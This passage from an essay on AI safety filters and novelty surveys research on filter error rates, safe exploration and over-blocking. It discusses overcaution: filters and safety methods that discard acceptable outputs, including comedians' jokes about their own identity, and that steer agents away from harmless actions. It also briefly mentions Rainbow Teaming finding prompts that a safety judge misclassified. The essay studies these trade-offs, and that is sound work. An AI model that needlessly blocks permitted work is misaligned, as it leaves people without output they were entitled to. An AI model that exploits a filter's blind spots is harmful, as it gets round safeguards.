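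No known experiment measures a filter's error rate as selection for novelty gets stronger. The closest evidence comes from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which trained models to predict people's judgments in a simple navigation task. Models that learned only from places the agent had visited, few of which were unsafe, failed to recognise unsafe places, and the agents that relied on them often crashed. The paper's own method, which asks people about hypothetical behaviour, identified every unsafe place in the test without the agent visiting any. This suggests that designers can reduce a filter's errors by labelling strange cases in advance, at least where they can generate the right ones.

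Ordinary optimisation can also exploit a filter's mistakes. An agent that looks for low-cost actions will tend to find those whose cost its model underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tried to correct for this by adding a constant to every cost estimate. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so a uniform safety margin isn't a reliable fix. An extra cost based on the agent's memory worked better.

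Rainbow Teaming is a real case of a search for variety finding a filter's errors, since it turned up prompts that its judge got wrong. But it also rewarded unsafety, so we can't tell how much the search for variety contributed.

### Acceptable novelty lost to caution

A stricter filter misses fewer violations but discards more acceptable outputs. If 1% of outputs are violations, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, then out of 1,000 outputs it blocks 9 violations and about 50 acceptable ones. That is clearly worthwhile if the violations are recipes for poison, but may not be if they are mildly rude jokes. The acceptable outputs it blocks may also include many of the most original, because a filter that is less reliable on unfamiliar cases can err in either direction.

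In 2023, Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind held writing workshops with 20 comedians who used AI in their work. Most found the language models' material bland. Participants also objected that the models' moderation erased minority groups and their perspectives, which they called a form of censorship. A filter without information about the speaker can classify a comedian's joke about their own identity as an attack on that group.

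But the blandness may come from training on human preferences, which makes models favour familiar text even where no safety rule applies, so removing the filter might not make the jokes more original. Comparing the same model with and without its filter would show how much each contributes.

Over-caution also slows down exploring agents. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier safety method that treats an action as unsafe if its estimated value is below the average for the available actions. In a completely safe room where three actions have a value of 10 and a fourth has a value of 9.9, that method steers the agent away from the fourth. The paper proposes first checking whether the agent is in a dangerous situation, and restricting its actions only if it is. Refusal-gated decoding applies the same principle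 to language models.
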